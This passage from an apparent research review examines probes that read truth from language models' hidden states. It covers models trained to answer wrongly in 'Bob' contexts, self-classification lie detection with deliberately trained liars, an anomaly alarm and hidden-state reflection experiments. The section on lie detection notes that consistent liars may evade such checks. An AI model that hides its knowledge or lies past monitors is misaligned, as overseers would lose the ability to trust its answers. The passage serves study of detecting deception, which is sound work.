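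| Probe | Alice to Bob, all questions | Alice's easy to Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, single prompt | 81% | 68% |
| Difference in means, single prompt | 76% | 69% |
| Logistic regression, contrast pair | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means, contrast pair | 85% | 72% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| Top principal component | 66% | 54% |

A difference-in-means probe uses the direction from the average false example to the average true one. The best result on hard questions, 75%, corresponds to an AUC of about 0.79. A probe trained on the correct answers in Bob's own prompts reached 0.862, which shows that the model's hidden states contained more information about those answers than the best result captured. The same kind of probe reached 0.867 in Alice's prompts, so training the model to give wrong answers for Bob had barely reduced the information about the right ones.

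In the middle layers, the probes mostly kept tracking the truth, but in later layers they sometimes followed the model's wrong output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that kept at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing. If the best AUC were 0.90, that would be the first layer to reach 0.88. A researcher can apply this rule using only the probe's training data, without knowing how the probe performs on Bob's prompts.

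### What pairs add when labels are available

Contrast pairs raised the share recovered by logistic regression by seven or eight percentage points, and the share recovered by the difference in means by three to nine. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pairing, because the pair probes had the answer word and two hidden states, whereas the others had one hidden state from before any answer. Still, answer-appended prompts seem useful even to someone who has labels and doesn't need CCS.

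The results for label-free methods are less encouraging. These methods did worse when their training data included Bob's questions and the hard ones, even though learning from questions nobody can label should be their main advantage. CCS recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when trained on Alice's easy ones, but only 15% when trained on all the questions. For the top principal component, recovery fell from 54% to 36%. Bob's errors may have added another prominent yes/no feature for these methods to find. That would fit the failures in the previous section, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

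An advantage of CCS and the principal component is that they seldom switched to Bob's answers, and their performance on Alice's prompts was a good guide to performance on Bob's. A supervised probe could do well on Alice's prompts and then unexpectedly follow the output on Bob's. Mallen and colleagues suggest looking for a supervised method that shares this advantage.

With varied wording, using at least ten templates per dataset, the share CCS recovered on Mistral 7B fell from 67% to −1%, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Putting the varied text into a standard frame that ended with "Is the statement factually correct?" raised CCS to 52%.

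The models were small, between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, and the errors were artificial. Each model learned the right and wrong answers in the same training, and a name marked which was which. A model could instead use a single rule that matched the truth on every question people can check, but not on the others. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't address this case, where there would be no honest context to learn from.

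### The model's view or a character's

A probe that still works after the change from Alice to Bob may not be reading the model's own belief. Alice is a character too, and she is right in all 12 datasets, so a probe that tracked what Alice would say would pass all of these tests.

In some datasets, the question is explicitly about the character. In the capitals prompt, for example, the question is "Does Bob think that" a certain city is the capital. If Bob believes that the largest city is always the capital, "Yes" can be a true answer about Bob even when the city isn't the capital. The model's output could then differ from the probe's reading without either having to be a lie, because the output would be about Bob's belief and the reading would be about whether the city is the capital.

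Before running their experiments, Mallen and colleagues considered three ways in which a model might represent its characters' knowledge:

- The model represents what a character knows only in prompts where that character appears.
- It represents every character's knowledge in all prompts, and a probe can read each one anywhere.
- It represents the truth, or the view of some typical character, in all prompts, and adjusts the output to fit whoever is speaking.

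Alice's probes worked on Bob's prompts, which counts against the first option. Probes trained on Bob's answers also didn't simply follow the output on Alice's prompts. If Bob's answers can still be read when he is absent, an answer's persistence across contexts doesn't show that the model believes it. However, Bob's rules often depend on simple properties of the text, such as whether it contains "not". A model could represent those properties without representing anything about Bob.

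The name "Bob" might also trigger a learned reflex without the model representing a person with opinions at all. Better evidence would come from several characters with different beliefs, none of whom is always right. Changing the character should change a reading of that character's view but not a reading of the model's own belief. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with Alice's stated opinions show that label-free probes can easily pick up the character's view.

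### When the probe and the answer disagree naturally

Researchers trained the quirky models to give answers that disagree with their hidden states. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, April 2026) looks for the same kind of disagreement in models that were not trained to show it. It tests whether models recognise two kinds of analogy. One task is to match short stories that illustrate the same proverb. The other is to find passages in Augustine's Latin sermons that share a rhetorical pattern with a given passage.

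Both tasks required ranking several candidates. The score, mean average precision, reaches 1 if every true match ranks above every other candidate.

| Method | Stories | Sermons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 models, best probe | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 models, prompted | 0.35 | 0.17–0.18 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 0.82 | 0.90–0.91 |
| Distance between passages alone | not tested | 0.98 |

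On the stories, the probes found nothing beyond what the same models could express. On the sermons, the probe scored about five times as high as the written ratings. McGovern and colleagues conclude that the models encode rhetorical structure but can't use it when prompted.

The last row of the table makes that conclusion doubtful. Matching passages tend to be close together, and a rule based only on distance beat every probe. The researchers ran each whole sermon through the model before taking the hidden states, so nearby passages shared much of their context, which a probe could use. In the prompted version, they shuffled the candidates to remove clues about position. The probe and the prompted model therefore had different information, which could explain much of the gap.

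McGovern and colleagues couldn't measure the gap between probing and prompting in GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 because they had no access to those models' hidden states. Prompting the strong closed models did work as well as probing the small Llama models, which might suggest that the gap closes as models improve. Villuri and colleagues' test of logical conclusions offers a closer comparison. The probe's advantage over the output margin was much smaller in the two larger models than in the smallest one, but the test covered only one task and one family of models, and the larger models scored so close to perfect that there was little room for a gap.

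When training makes a model's output disagree with its hidden states, the disagreement can persist in more capable models. Among the quirky models, probes recovered a larger share of the gap when the base model was more capable. It seems plausible that as models get stronger, their outputs better reflect what they have learned when nothing discourages it, and their hidden states become more informative when training pushes the output away from the truth. No experiment here has tested both effects on the same current model.

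Disagreement between a probe and an answer is also useful only if simpler checks miss it. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports that asking a model to classify whether its own statements were truthful gave an average AUC of 0.82. The average included lies that the researchers had trained the model to tell. The best technique, which used a model trained for honesty as the classifier, reached 0.88. The lying models had not learned to defend their lies when asked to judge them, so a model that lies more consistently could be much harder to catch this way. Still, any probe for hidden beliefs should beat this baseline.

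The probe can also serve as an alarm, even if its answers aren't trusted. Mallen and colleagues collected the probe scores from every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual each new question's scores were by comparison. This detector, built without any examples of Bob's behaviour, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUC of up to 0.95. It can show that something in the model has changed, but not whether the change is harmful or what the right answer is.

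### Changing the hidden states

To test whether a model uses the direction a probe has found, researchers intervene on a hidden state by moving it along that direction while the model is running, then let the later layers continue from the altered state. If the model relies on the direction, its behavior should change.

Mallen and colleagues reflected hidden states to the opposite side of the average. If $w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and $\mu$ is the average hidden state, the new state is

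$$h' = h - 2\left[w^{\top}(h - \mu)\right]w$$

Suppose the state is (3, 1), the average is (1, 1) and the direction is (1, 0). The state lies 2 above the average along that direction, so the reflection moves it to 2 below, at (−1, 1), and leaves the second number unchanged.

They then checked how well the model's output still matched Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. Reflecting along the difference-in-means direction reduced this match much more than reflecting along the logistic regression direction, which agrees with earlier work by Marks and Tegmark. It also shows that a direction can classify well without being a good way to change the model's behaviour.

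Schouten and Bloem explain why the direction that best separates true from false texts can differ from the direction along which a state must move for the model to treat a true text as false. Suppose a true text adds (1, 0) to the hidden state, a false text subtracts it, and an unrelated feature adds a multiple of (1, 1). The best classifier uses the weights (1, −1), because they cancel the unrelated feature. But to make the model treat a true text as false without changing that feature, a researcher has to move the state along (1, 0). Moving it along (1, −1) far enough to reverse the classifier's score also increases the unrelated feature, so any change in the output could be due to either truth or that feature.

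An effect on the output doesn't always indicate a belief, either. In the last layer, the margin between "Yes" and "No" depends on a single direction. If a probe there has found that direction, reflecting the state along it necessarily reverses the margin around its average. The answer may change, but the reversal would happen whether the direction carried the model's belief, Bob's opinion or a bias towards "No".

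An intervention in the middle layers would be more informative, since the model still has computation to do after them. Probes on quirky models tracked the truth best in these layers, but Mallen and colleagues found that intervening there had relatively small effects. In the earliest layers, every kind of reflection reduced the output to guessing, probably because the altered states were unlike anything the model normally processes. The small effects in the middle layers are also hard to interpret, because errors from an unnatural state can build up in later layers. A weak effect could also mean that the model stores the same information in several places and uses another copy.

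A belief should affect more than the answer to one question. If a model came to treat "It is raining" as false, its answer to "Is the ground getting wet?" should change too. Schouten and colleagues came closest to testing this when they altered the hidden states of a premise and found that the readings for related hypotheses shifted somewhat in the expected direction. But the premises came from the prompt, so the model may have been working out what follows from a text without accepting it as true.
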